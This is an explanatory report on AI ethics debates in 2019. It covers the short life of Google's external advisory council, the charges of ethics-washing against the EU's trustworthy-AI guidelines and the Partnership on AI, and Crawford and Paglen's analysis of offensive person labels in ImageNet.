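# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2019: Google's advisory council, the charge of ethics-washing, and the studies of ImageNet and a health algorithm

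## AI ethics at the start of 2019, and Google's advisory council

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to detect, measure and correct differences in the way automated systems treat groups of people. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The maker of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the gender of up to a third of darker-skinned women, but of fewer than one in a hundred lighter-skinned men.

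Many such systems rely on machine learning, which means they learn from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Each example usually has a label, the answer that the system learns to predict. The label for a photograph might be "woman", and the label for a patient's record might be the cost of the next year's care. A system that learns from few dark-skinned faces will tend to do badly on them, and if the people who wrote the labels were careless or prejudiced, the system learns their mistakes and prejudices.

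By early 2019 companies and governments were responding to these worries largely with published principles and review boards. Some critics called this ethics-washing. The researcher Ben Wagner described it as "using ethics as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation", as quoted in O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. The charge is hard to prove because it concerns motive.

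Google's AI Principles grew out of a staff protest. In 2018 some 4,000 employees learned of the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone imagery, and signed a petition against building technology for warfare, according to CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019). Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published the principles, which included a list of uses it would not pursue. That November about 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. They were protesting large payouts to accused executives, including $90 million to Andy Rubin of Android, according to Youn's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation* (2019).

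### The council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC. Walker (2019) wrote in the announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, that the council would consider hard questions arising under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times during 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarizing the discussions. Members would speak for themselves, not their institutions.

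There were eight of them:

- Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy at Carnegie Mellon University
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
- Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher with a background in psychology, at the University of Bath
- William J. Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
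- De Kai, who works on machine translation and other language technology in Hong Kong
- Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher of information, who also sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone and automation company Trumbull
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington

The last two drew the objections. Gibbens had served in the US Air Force and managed engineering for its Global Hawk drone, according to the biographies Google (2019) released, and her company, Trumbull, worked for the defence industry. Her appointment revived the argument over military work for employees who had fought Project Maven a year earlier.

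James provoked far more anger. Heritage opposed legal protections for gay and transgender people and took a hard line on immigration. James had recently tweeted that the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination by sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, was "anything but equality". One of the employees who drafted the protest letter told MIT Technology Review (*Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council*, 2019) that AI systems sometimes misidentify transgender people, and that the systems fail for the same groups that Heritage's policies already aimed to harm. This is a better argument than the general one about Google's values, because fairness was one of the two subjects Google had named for the council.

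Acquisti pulled out on 30 March, writing on Twitter that the council was not "the right forum" for work on fairness and inclusion. On 1 April a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published its letter demanding James's removal. By that evening 855 employees and 143 outsiders had signed it. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) later gave the number of employees as 2,476, and more than 300 academics and campaigners also signed.

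Someone at Google who took credit for James's appointment had said that she was there for "diversity of thought". In a passage that Boing Boing (2019) reproduced, the petitioners called this "a weaponization of the language of diversity" and argued that a seat on the council marked her views as worth weighing in Google's decisions.

On 4 April Google ended the council, saying in a short statement that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". The council had lasted nine days and had never met.

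### The wrong people, or no power

Critics made two complaints about ATEAC that call for different remedies. Some thought Google had picked the wrong people. Others thought a council without power could not have worked with any members.

The petition was mostly a complaint about who sat on the council. It demanded the removal of one member, though it also called for representatives of vulnerable communities to be "at the center of decision-making". After the council was cancelled, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* canvassed a dozen experts, several of whom made similar complaints. Patrick Lin, who runs an ethics group at Cal Poly, pointed out that the council had only one philosopher, and compared it to a council on law with one lawyer. Buolamwini, co-author of the 2018 face-analysis study, wanted seats for people whose expertise was their own experience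 of AI systems. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organization Project Include, faulted Google for not telling the members who their colleagues would be.

Bryson disputed the premise of Lin's complaint in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019). She argued that ATEAC was never an ethics board, so not every member needed to know ethics, machine learning or law. Google had told her it wanted people who knew things the company did not, and who would say bluntly what they thought but could still sit at a table and change their minds. She thought it had assembled exactly that kind of council.

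The complaint that the council lacked power is harder to answer. Kelsey Piper, in Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019), called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that four meetings were enough for anyone to understand what Google was doing, let alone influence it. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University argued that quarterly discussions could not keep up with Google's engineers, who revise their products continually. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, wanted boards to have "real oversight authority" and public criteria for choosing members. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted a board that could refuse projects.

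Jake Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society explained why companies resist giving a board that power. He said "ethics" covers both the daily work of finding and reducing harm, such as running a bias test, and the judgement that a product line should not exist. Companies, he said, welcome the first and are terrified of the second. ATEAC's terms fit that description, since Google could accept a suggestion about testing and ignore one about cancelling a product.

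Bryson agreed that the council was never meant to have executive control over Google, but she did not think this made it worthless. At its first meeting, the council was due to spend a whole day reviewing Google's draft policy on face recognition, and the people she had dealt with at the company seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. She wrote that everyone would be less safe without that meeting, especially the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council. She had also told the Associated Press that companies like Google have a selfish reason to listen, because they worry about liability and need to show that they tried to build their products properly.

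That is a real reason to think the advice might have mattered, but the evidence goes little further. The council never discussed the policy, so nobody can say whether eight outspoken people would have changed it. Bryson's claim about safety and Piper's claim about futility are both untested. The two interventions that visibly changed what Google did in this period, over Maven and ATEAC, both came from employees. In the case of ATEAC, employees had asked for a better source of outside advice, and Google scrapped the one it had.

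### What the members said

A week after the cancellation, James (2019) gave her side in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, first published in the *Washington Post*. She wrote that she had accepted the invitation to contribute a conservative view and to test her thinking against people who might disagree. Heritage depended on Google search and YouTube to reach its audience, and the invitation had reassured her after reports that Google suppressed conservative voices. Then employees called her a bigot, which she found an odd word for a 69-year-old Black woman who had grown up fighting segregation. In 1961, aged twelve, she was one of about two dozen Black children who integrated a white junior high school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that the hostility in 2019 reminded her of that. In her view, Google had "given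 in to the mentality of a rage mob", and her fellow members had lost the chance to question her about what they might see as a contradiction between her policy views and her acceptance of every person.

The essay describes well how it felt to be the target of the campaign, and it makes a fair point about the lost chance to argue. It does not address the tweets about the Equality Act, which were the petitioners' main evidence.

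Floridi opposed James's appointment but stayed on the council. He wrote on Facebook that asking for her advice was "a grave error", that he hoped she would resign, and that he had recommended that Google remove her. As The Register reported in *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019), he had not known in advance who the other members would be, and he was not convinced that "resigning before even trying" was the best course, since he could leave later if he made no difference.

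Bryson had also defended staying, partly because she would rather try to persuade James in person than shun her. The way Google ended the council shook her more than the protest had. She had expected the company either to stand by a careful decision or to fix a bad one, and had not believed those who predicted it would just drop the council. On 5 April she wrote, "I was wrong, and the people who called me naive were right."

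### The retaliation claims

Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group and had helped to organize the 2018 walkout, welcomed the end of ATEAC. Common Dreams quoted her praising colleagues who demanded tech ethics centred on justice, "not ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". HuffPost later mistakenly wrote that she had co-founded the council, and Peoples Dispatch's *Organizers of 2018 Google walkout allege retaliation from management* (2019) mistakenly described her as part of it. She had co-founded a different body, the AI Now Institute at New York University, with the researcher Kate Crawford.

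On 22 April Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, a YouTube marketing manager who had also helped organize the walkout, posted an internal letter accusing Google of retaliating against them. Kowitt (2019) reports in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* that ten other employees signed it.

Whittaker wrote that just after Google announced the end of ATEAC, the company told her that her role would change "dramatically" and that, to stay, she would have to abandon her work on AI ethics and at AI Now. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout, Google told her it would demote her, take away half the people who reported to her and drop a project it had already approved. She said that after she complained to human resources and to her vice president, her manager ignored her, her work went to colleagues, and the company told her to go on medical leave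 although she was not ill. Management investigated and reversed the demotion, "at least on paper", only after she hired a lawyer.

Google denied it the same day. A spokeswoman said that the company regularly reassigns and reorganizes employees and teams, and that "there has been no retaliation here." Her statement contradicts the two women's explanation of why their jobs had changed, but not most of their account of the changes.

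Whittaker and Stapleton held a town hall on 26 April. About 10,000 employees watched it live or afterwards, according to an internal post described in Kowitt's *Google Employees Call for 'May 1 Day of Action'* (2019). The post also called for a day of protest on 1 May. Someone had already filed a charge of retaliation with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers who organize. The agency's case record, *Google, LLC* (2019), shows that the charge was filed in New York on 22 April, the day of the letter. The timing suggests a link to the letter, but the record identifies the complainant only as an individual, and Eidelson and Bergen (2019), in *Google Accused of Retaliating Against Staff in New Labor Case*, could not establish who it was.

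Stapleton left around the start of June. In a farewell memo she wrote that the heads of her department had branded her with "a kind of scarlet letter", and she also gave her pregnancy as "the short explanation" for leaving. Google told HuffPost that its employee relations team had investigated her claims and found no evidence of retaliation, and that her managers had given her a team award for her role in the walkout. Whittaker left in July. In a note to colleagues, which GoogleWalkout posted in *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, she called ethical principles and in-house reviews "a positive step" but said they fell well short of what was needed. She had come to think that her own inclusion in discussions was more about the appearance of debate.

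No public ruling ever decided whether Google punished the two women for organizing, so the claim remains an allegation. The labor board approved the withdrawal of the New York charge on 13 December 2019, which closed the case without a decision on whether Google had broken the law. The only investigation with a published result was Google's own internal inquiry, which concerned only Stapleton. Nobody disputes that the two women made their claims and that both left within three months.

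Other labor cases against Google from these years are easy to confuse with this one. A settlement in September 2019 concerned a different employee, Cernekee, and required no admission of a violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Workers Free to Talk Pay, Diversity Under NLRB Settlement*. JURIST's *US labor board files complaint against Google for acting against employees* (2020) reports that in December 2020 the board formally accused Google of unlawfully monitoring, questioning and firing other activist employees in 2019. One of them, the engineer Laurence Berland, reached a private settlement in 2021, according to Eidelson (2021), in *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*. The 2020 complaint lends some weight to the letter's wider claim of a "culture of retaliation", since the agency's lawyers thought there was a case to bring, but it does not prove that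 Google retaliated against Whittaker or Stapleton.

### After the council

Google promised in April 2019 to "find different ways of getting outside opinions", but it does not appear to have set up another public council of the same kind. In a 2025 report on responsible AI, Google mentions drawing on "external domain expertise" to understand emerging risks, which could mean a standing panel, a few paid consultants, or something in between.

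The principles that ATEAC was supposed to help interpret have changed much more. On 4 February 2025 Google removed a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) lists the section's four entries as weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that contravened principles of international law. The new text, which Quartz compared with the old, no longer rules out building weapons. It promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to keep the work in line with, among other things, "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

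The privacy group EPIC called this a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) and traced the promise to the Maven protests. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, had already complained in 2019 that Google had no well-defined way of enforcing its principles and that the whole enterprise was self-regulation. Undoing a binding rule against AI weapons would have required a legislature or a regulator, but Google could undo its own rule by publishing a new version of its principles, and it did so less than seven years after publishing the first.

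The 2025 version was still in force the following year, when Google (2026) described its work as guided by the principles "which we updated last year". Some staff were still pushing for limits. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee of Google's AI laboratory recalls telling Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in February 2026 that the company should leave the supply chain of the US Department of Homeland Security. Dean suggested emailing a few people, starting with the chief executive.

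## The charge of ethics-washing: the EU guidelines and "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'"

The European Union can pass laws that bind every company selling in its market, but like Google, it began with voluntary principles. In June 2018 the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws, set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). It asked the group for ethics guidelines and, separately, for recommendations on policy and investment. On 8 April 2019, four days after Google dropped ATEAC, the group presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI.

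### What the guidelines contain

The group called AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covers the social setting as well as the engineering, because a well-meant system can still do harm. For the ethical part the group chose four principles, grounded in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system reached its decision. From these it derived seven requirements, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out:

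- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and supervise the system
- technical robustness and safety, including a fallback plan for when something goes wrong
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability, including audits and redress for people the system has harmed

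An assessment list turns each requirement into questions for developers. Smuha (2019), a lawyer who had coordinated the group for the Commission, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the group had wanted to try the list on a few real cases before publishing it but ran out of time. Instead, the Commission invited organizations to test the list between June and December 2019, and the group published a final version as a self-assessment checklist in July 2020.

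No law required anyone to use the guidelines. Some of the roughly 500 people who commented on the first draft suspected ethics-washing, partly because the draft blurred the line between legal and ethical duties. The group responded by making "lawful" a separate condition and stressing again that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation.

### Metzinger's account

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented Europe's universities in the group, attacked the guidelines within a day. In slides for a March 2019 panel, which the European Parliament (2019) published, he had defined ethics-washing as cultivating ethical debate to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

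His main evidence was the fate of the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group had assigned Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. The list the two drew up included research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens as in China, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are, according to Klöver and Fanta in *No red lines*. Industry members then pushed to delete the phrase "red lines" and the word "non-negotiable", and both were removed. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC, who was also a member, mainly blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

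The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the first text the public saw, had already replaced the phrase in the section's heading with "Critical concerns raised by AI". A note said that members disagreed about how serious each concern was. The draft covers all the subjects on Metzinger's list, and the final version still gives covert systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as examples, but the group had dropped the prohibition.

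Smuha points out that the final text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and tells developers not to go ahead with a system where no acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger therefore overstated the case when he told Klöver and Fanta that no non-negotiable principles were left. But the text does not name any product or use that fails these requirements, so developers can decide that their own systems meet them.

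The group's membership made his account easier to believe. Metzinger's slides list 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among the 52. Klöver and Fanta count 26 members from companies and lobby associations combined, exactly half. The digital rights group Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member, complained of a business majority, which neither count supports. Pachl gave the more telling example of the software company SAP, which had an employee in the group, was also represented by Digitaleurope, and had the group's chairman on its supervisory board.

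Smuha replies that the group adopted its text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that any member could have attached a dissenting opinion. No one did, including Metzinger. But consensus also gives every faction something close to a veto, which is enough to keep a prohibition out of the text.

Metzinger disliked the title too. In an article for the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI will just behave badly more effectively. The group had kept the term but tried to meet this objection by stating that it covers the people and organizations around a system as well as the machine, which concedes his point about machines.

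In the same article he called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject" and added that the United States and China had nothing comparable. He thought the guidelines had an excellent basis in European rights but weak practical content.

### The quarrel over long-term risks

The December draft had also named distant dangers that it considered very unlikely but potentially very harmful: artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who also sat on Google's council, threatened to withdraw if the passage stayed. The final text keeps a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, though Klöver and Fanta write that only a footnote remained. The examples moved to that footnote,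 which adds that many members found them unrealistic.

This cut is poor evidence of industry capture. Dignum and Floridi were academics, and Smuha says the two sides often did not match the stakeholder groups. She recalls that the argument went on until the last hour of the last meeting. Metzinger was not the only member likely to take such risks seriously, since the group also included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival.

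Near the end, Metzinger got help from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalls that the two prepared some text together, none of which reached the final version. He does not say what it was about. Long-term risk seems the likely subject, given his interests and the timing, but this is uncertain because Metzinger's complaint, which Häggström quotes with approval, also covers concrete applications and case studies. Five years later, Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, repeated the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two communities "despise each other".

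### From guidelines to law

Smuha thought critics were wrong to blame the expert group because the guidelines were not binding. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and expert groups have no power to make law. This defends the group's members but not the Commission, and Metzinger had accused politicians as well as companies of using ethics as a substitute for regulation.

Her better argument is that the guidelines were only half of the group's job. On 26 June 2019 the group published its policy and investment recommendations, 33 of them by the European Commission's count. It called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance oversight for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. In April, Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI* had criticized the group's make-up but made a similar argument,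 that the guidelines could only be a first step but principles grounded in existing rights should be easier to turn into law. Access Now wanted the Commission to set the red lines itself.

Klöver and Fanta found one concrete case in which the guidelines delayed work on legislation. In November 2018 the group suspended its discussion of new laws because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. This suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. The recommendations still came out about when the Commission had wanted them, so the pause cannot have caused much delay.

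In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They praised compulsory checks on AI before it goes on sale as the White Paper's strongest proposal, but objected that it covered only high-risk sectors.

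Checks of this kind became central to the EU's 2024 AI Act. The Act adopted the seven requirements unevenly. Its recital 27, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 27*, lists all seven as non-binding. But providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, have legal duties on human oversight, accuracy and robustness, data governance, transparency and record-keeping. The Act leaves environmental well-being mostly to voluntary codes.

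Metzinger's red lines are a harder test of whether the first step led anywhere:

| Red line in 2018 | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Bans it where it leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated bad treatment |
| Identification by facial recognition | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as terrorist threats and searches for missing people |
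| AI that conceals what it is | Requires disclosure |
| Autonomous weapons | Leaves military AI out altogether |

The Act also bans several practices that Klöver and Fanta do not mention among the red lines. These include harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, inferring emotions at work or school, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, using biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation, and predicting crimes from profiling alone.

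The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties, which are the closest to the 2019 requirements, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

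The guidelines did not take the place of binding rules. It is impossible to know whether the law would have come sooner or been stricter without them. Metzinger's narrower claim, that industry weakened the text, is better supported, because Pachl gave the same account and Bonefeld-Dahl did not dispute it. In Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), Metzinger said that companies had openly threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them. He blamed the arms lobby for the omission of autonomous weapons, which the draft law had set aside in a single sentence. He also granted that industry had one good argument, that strict standards could drive research to countries with lower ones.

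### Ochigame's three kinds of regulation

In December 2019, Rodrigo Ochigame made a related charge against university research in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, in the group of its director, Joichi Ito. Ito also financed projects through a $27 million ethics fund based at the lab and at Harvard.

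In August 2019 Ito apologized for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking underage girls, for the lab and for Ito's own investment funds. Ochigame immediately stopped working at the lab. Ito later resigned from MIT and several boards, and The New Yorker revealed that he had taken steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records. These events prompted Ochigame to publish what people at the lab had been writing to each other, though they have no bearing on the quality of its ethics research.

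Ochigame distinguishes three things a government can do about a technology:

1. It can pass no law, which leaves ethical principles voluntary.
2. It can regulate moderately, by encouraging or requiring technical adjustments that do not seriously hurt profits.
3. It can restrict or ban the technology's use.

Ochigame argues that technology companies accept either no regulation or mild regulation, but fight laws that would restrict or ban their products. Talk of "ethical AI" helps them because it shifts the debate from whether to use a system to how to make it less biased. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law with requirements such as bias tests. Big firms may prefer a mild law to none, since they can afford the specialists who make a product comply.

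The scheme explains how a company can support regulation and still face a charge of ethics-washing. It also helps classify the EU's choices. The guidelines were entirely voluntary, while the AI Act mostly requires adjustments and bans a few uses.

### The bail statement

Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google and its AI company DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. Universities and charities also joined, including the Media Lab. In November 2018 the partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on S.B. 10, a California measure to replace cash bail. Courts would rely more on algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and the state's Judicial Council would have to address bias in those algorithms.

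Ochigame and three colleagues opposed risk assessment tools altogether. The tools learn from arrests and convictions, which are poor proxies for what people do because they also depend on whom the police choose to stop. The Partnership's draft listed minimum requirements for responsible use, such as valid data and later evaluation. One colleague warned Ito by email that the draft would "validate the use" of risk assessment by treating the problem as a technical one. Another wrote that non-profit members had no power in the Partnership and that their names only lent it legitimacy. The group urged Ito to leave the Partnership, but the lab stayed, although he agreed with much of the criticism.

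The emails are good evidence that insiders made these objections at the time and that the Media Lab lent its name anyway, but weaker evidence of a corporate plan. In the Intercept essay, Ochigame notes that none of the Partnership's major companies sold pretrial risk tools, so they had little money at stake in this measure. Ochigame takes this as the reason they could concede a sentence in the final statement reporting many experts' view that a score alone can never justify detention. It could equally mean that the staff sincerely thought better tools were possible.

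The Partnership's public report of April 2019 was also tougher than the phrase "responsible use" suggests. It set out ten requirements, said they were largely unfulfilled, and advised authorities to address them before using the tools any further. California voters rejected S.B. 10 in a referendum in November 2020, so it never took effect.

Ito's private remarks are more damaging. He complained to David Siegel, co-chairman of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that work badly. Before a meeting in January 2019 with Mustafa Suleyman, the Partnership's founding co-chair, Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be more than "white washing", and that it was "just taking the trajectory that these things take". Ito was admitting that the Partnership had ended up as whitewashing, but he denied that Suleyman had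 intended this. His account fits a project that weakened over time at least as well as one that companies designed to be weak. Neither man responded to requests for comment.

### Who pays for AI ethics

Ochigame also lists links between companies and research centres. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind helped fund the AI Now Institute, Data & Society started with a Microsoft grant, and a former Google vice president co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Facebook paid $7.5 million for an ethics centre in Munich.

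A list like this shows only who had an opportunity to influence research. AI Now's co-founder Meredith Whittaker helped organize the Google walkout, and people from both AI Now and Data & Society were among the critics of ATEAC. The essay itself discloses that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, funded both The Intercept and the MIT-Harvard ethics fund. Few readers would reject Ochigame's argument because of that link.

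Money can still shape a field without changing anyone's mind. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* found extensive industry funding ties among the EU's advisers, including Floridi, and suggests that academics who are critical of the big companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund. Measuring this effect would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers study and conclude.

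Christoph Lütge, head of the Munich centre, told Times Higher Education that the centre owed Facebook nothing, and that the outcome is what counts for ethics, whatever a company's motives. Metzinger had said that nobody believed Facebook was sincere. Lütge's standard is fair, but the centre was too new to have any outcomes to judge.

Ochigame concedes that the field, which the essay describes as "conjured by a corporate lobby", has also produced valuable and subtle work, above all from scholars in the humanities and social sciences. Ochigame also believes that Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of a 2012 paper by Microsoft scientists that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness, had honest intentions. Dwork told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that Microsoft's managers encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory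 problems".

Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted the essay in full in *Economies of Virtue*. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti gave an early reply to this kind of criticism in a 2020 paper for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that Ito's fund had helped to create. Bietti accepted that companies engage in ethics-washing but described an opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", in which critics reduce moral philosophy to what companies have made of it. In Bietti's view, moral argument belongs in democratic politics and helps people judge which laws they need.

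Ochigame comes close to the mistake at the end of the essay by arguing that moral deliberation about computing will remain subordinate to profit until there are enforceable restrictions. But Ochigame's case against jailing people based on a score is a moral argument, made before any such restriction existed. Metzinger avoided the mistake. He accused companies of ethics-washing, but he also asked the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on ethics, and he and Coeckelbergh protested when the Commission ignored the expert group's proposal for 720 professorships in the subject.

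## "Excavating AI": how ImageNet labelled people

Ochigame complained that "ethical AI" research turned political questions into technical ones. Three months earlier, Kate Crawford, who co-founded the AI Now Institute with Meredith Whittaker, and the artist Trevor Paglen had made a similar complaint about training data. Their *Excavating AI*, dated 19 September 2019, examined collections of pictures that researchers use to train image-recognition systems. Their main example was ImageNet, where they found photographs of ordinary people under labels such as "loser", "kleptomaniac" and "debtor".

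### How ImageNet got its labels

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford presented ImageNet in 2009 as a resource for teaching computers to recognize objects. It grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), co-written by some of ImageNet's creators, describes how the team built it.

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton began in 1985. It groups synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. The ImageNet team entered WordNet's nouns into several search engines, in several languages, and downloaded the results. Only about one result in ten was right, because search engines then relied mostly on captions. The team hired more than 50,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to check 160 million candidate pictures.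 Each worker saw a category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the ones that fitted. The team kept a picture if enough workers agreed.

The word "loser" came from WordNet, not from someone looking at a photograph. A search engine supplied the picture, and workers approved the match. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, blames the prejudices of these low-paid workers. They did contribute, since people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing, but the insults were on the list before any worker saw it. The ImageNet team had tried to drop every category that WordNet marked as offensive or derogatory, but had missed many.

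Crawford and Paglen count 2,833 subcategories under "person" (Yang and colleagues count 2,832). The subcategory with the most images is "gal", with 1,664, followed by "grandfather", "dad" and "chief executive officer".

### Three layers of a training set

Crawford and Paglen examine a training set at three layers and argue that each involves political choices. One layer is the taxonomy, which is the full set of categories and how they nest. ImageNet places "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual", which is itself under "sensualist", so it classifies a physical trait as a kind of sexual taste.

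The next layer is the class, or single category. ImageNet has separate classes for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", although a person's face doesn't show which rank they hold. The bottom layer is the individual labelled image. A photograph of a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat is labelled "snob".

Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. The team could delete the picture of the sleeping woman, but choosing better pictures would not fix the label "debtor", because a photograph cannot show whether someone owes money.

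### ImageNet Roulette

To show the labels in use, Paglen's studio built a web application called ImageNet Roulette. The studio trained a classifier only on images from the "person" categories, leaving out proper nouns. This left 2,395 categories, according to *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019). When a user uploaded a photograph, a face detector passed any faces it found to the classifier. The app then returned the photograph with a box and a label for each face. If the detector found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene.

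Barber was labelled "a person of no influence", and an editor at The Verge a "pipe smoker". Many people of colour were labelled with racial terms, some of them slurs. One Black user reported that every picture was labelled "Black", "Black African" or one of two older racial terms, although the possible labels included "doctor" and "parent".

The application showed that the offensive labels were in the data and that a classifier trained on them would apply them to strangers. In *ImageNet Roulette*, a page about the project, Paglen calls it a provocation that lets the training set "speak for itself". But the classifier was trained only on labels for people, so it had to return one of them, and researchers seldom used that part of ImageNet on its own.

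Most research used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, chosen for an annual competition that ended in 2017. A University of Toronto team won it in 2012 with a neural network, a victory that did much to start the present era of AI. The subset contains three person categories, scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player, though Crawford and Paglen wrongly write that it had none. Barber reports that other researchers and companies typically reused models trained on this subset, so Roulette's output is weak evidence of how products on the market behaved.

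Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who had studied bias in ImageNet, told Barber about a less visible problem. People appear in about 15 per cent of the images outside the person categories. A model can learn from these images to associate Black people with the label "basketball". Wong's concern applies to the widely used subset of ImageNet.

### No neutral standpoint

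Crawford and Paglen's strongest claim is that no one can build any training data, not just ImageNet, from a neutral or apolitical position, because someone always decides what the categories are and what a picture means. They conclude that there is no easy technical fix, whether by deleting offensive terms or by balancing skin tones.

"Excavating AI" examines Diversity in Faces, a collection of almost a million Flickr photographs that IBM published in January 2019. IBM made the collection in response to Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that the company's software did badly on darker-skinned faces, and meant it to be balanced by skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. IBM added measurements of facial symmetry and skull shape. Three online workers also guessed the age and gender of the person in each picture, with "male" and "female" as the only gender options.

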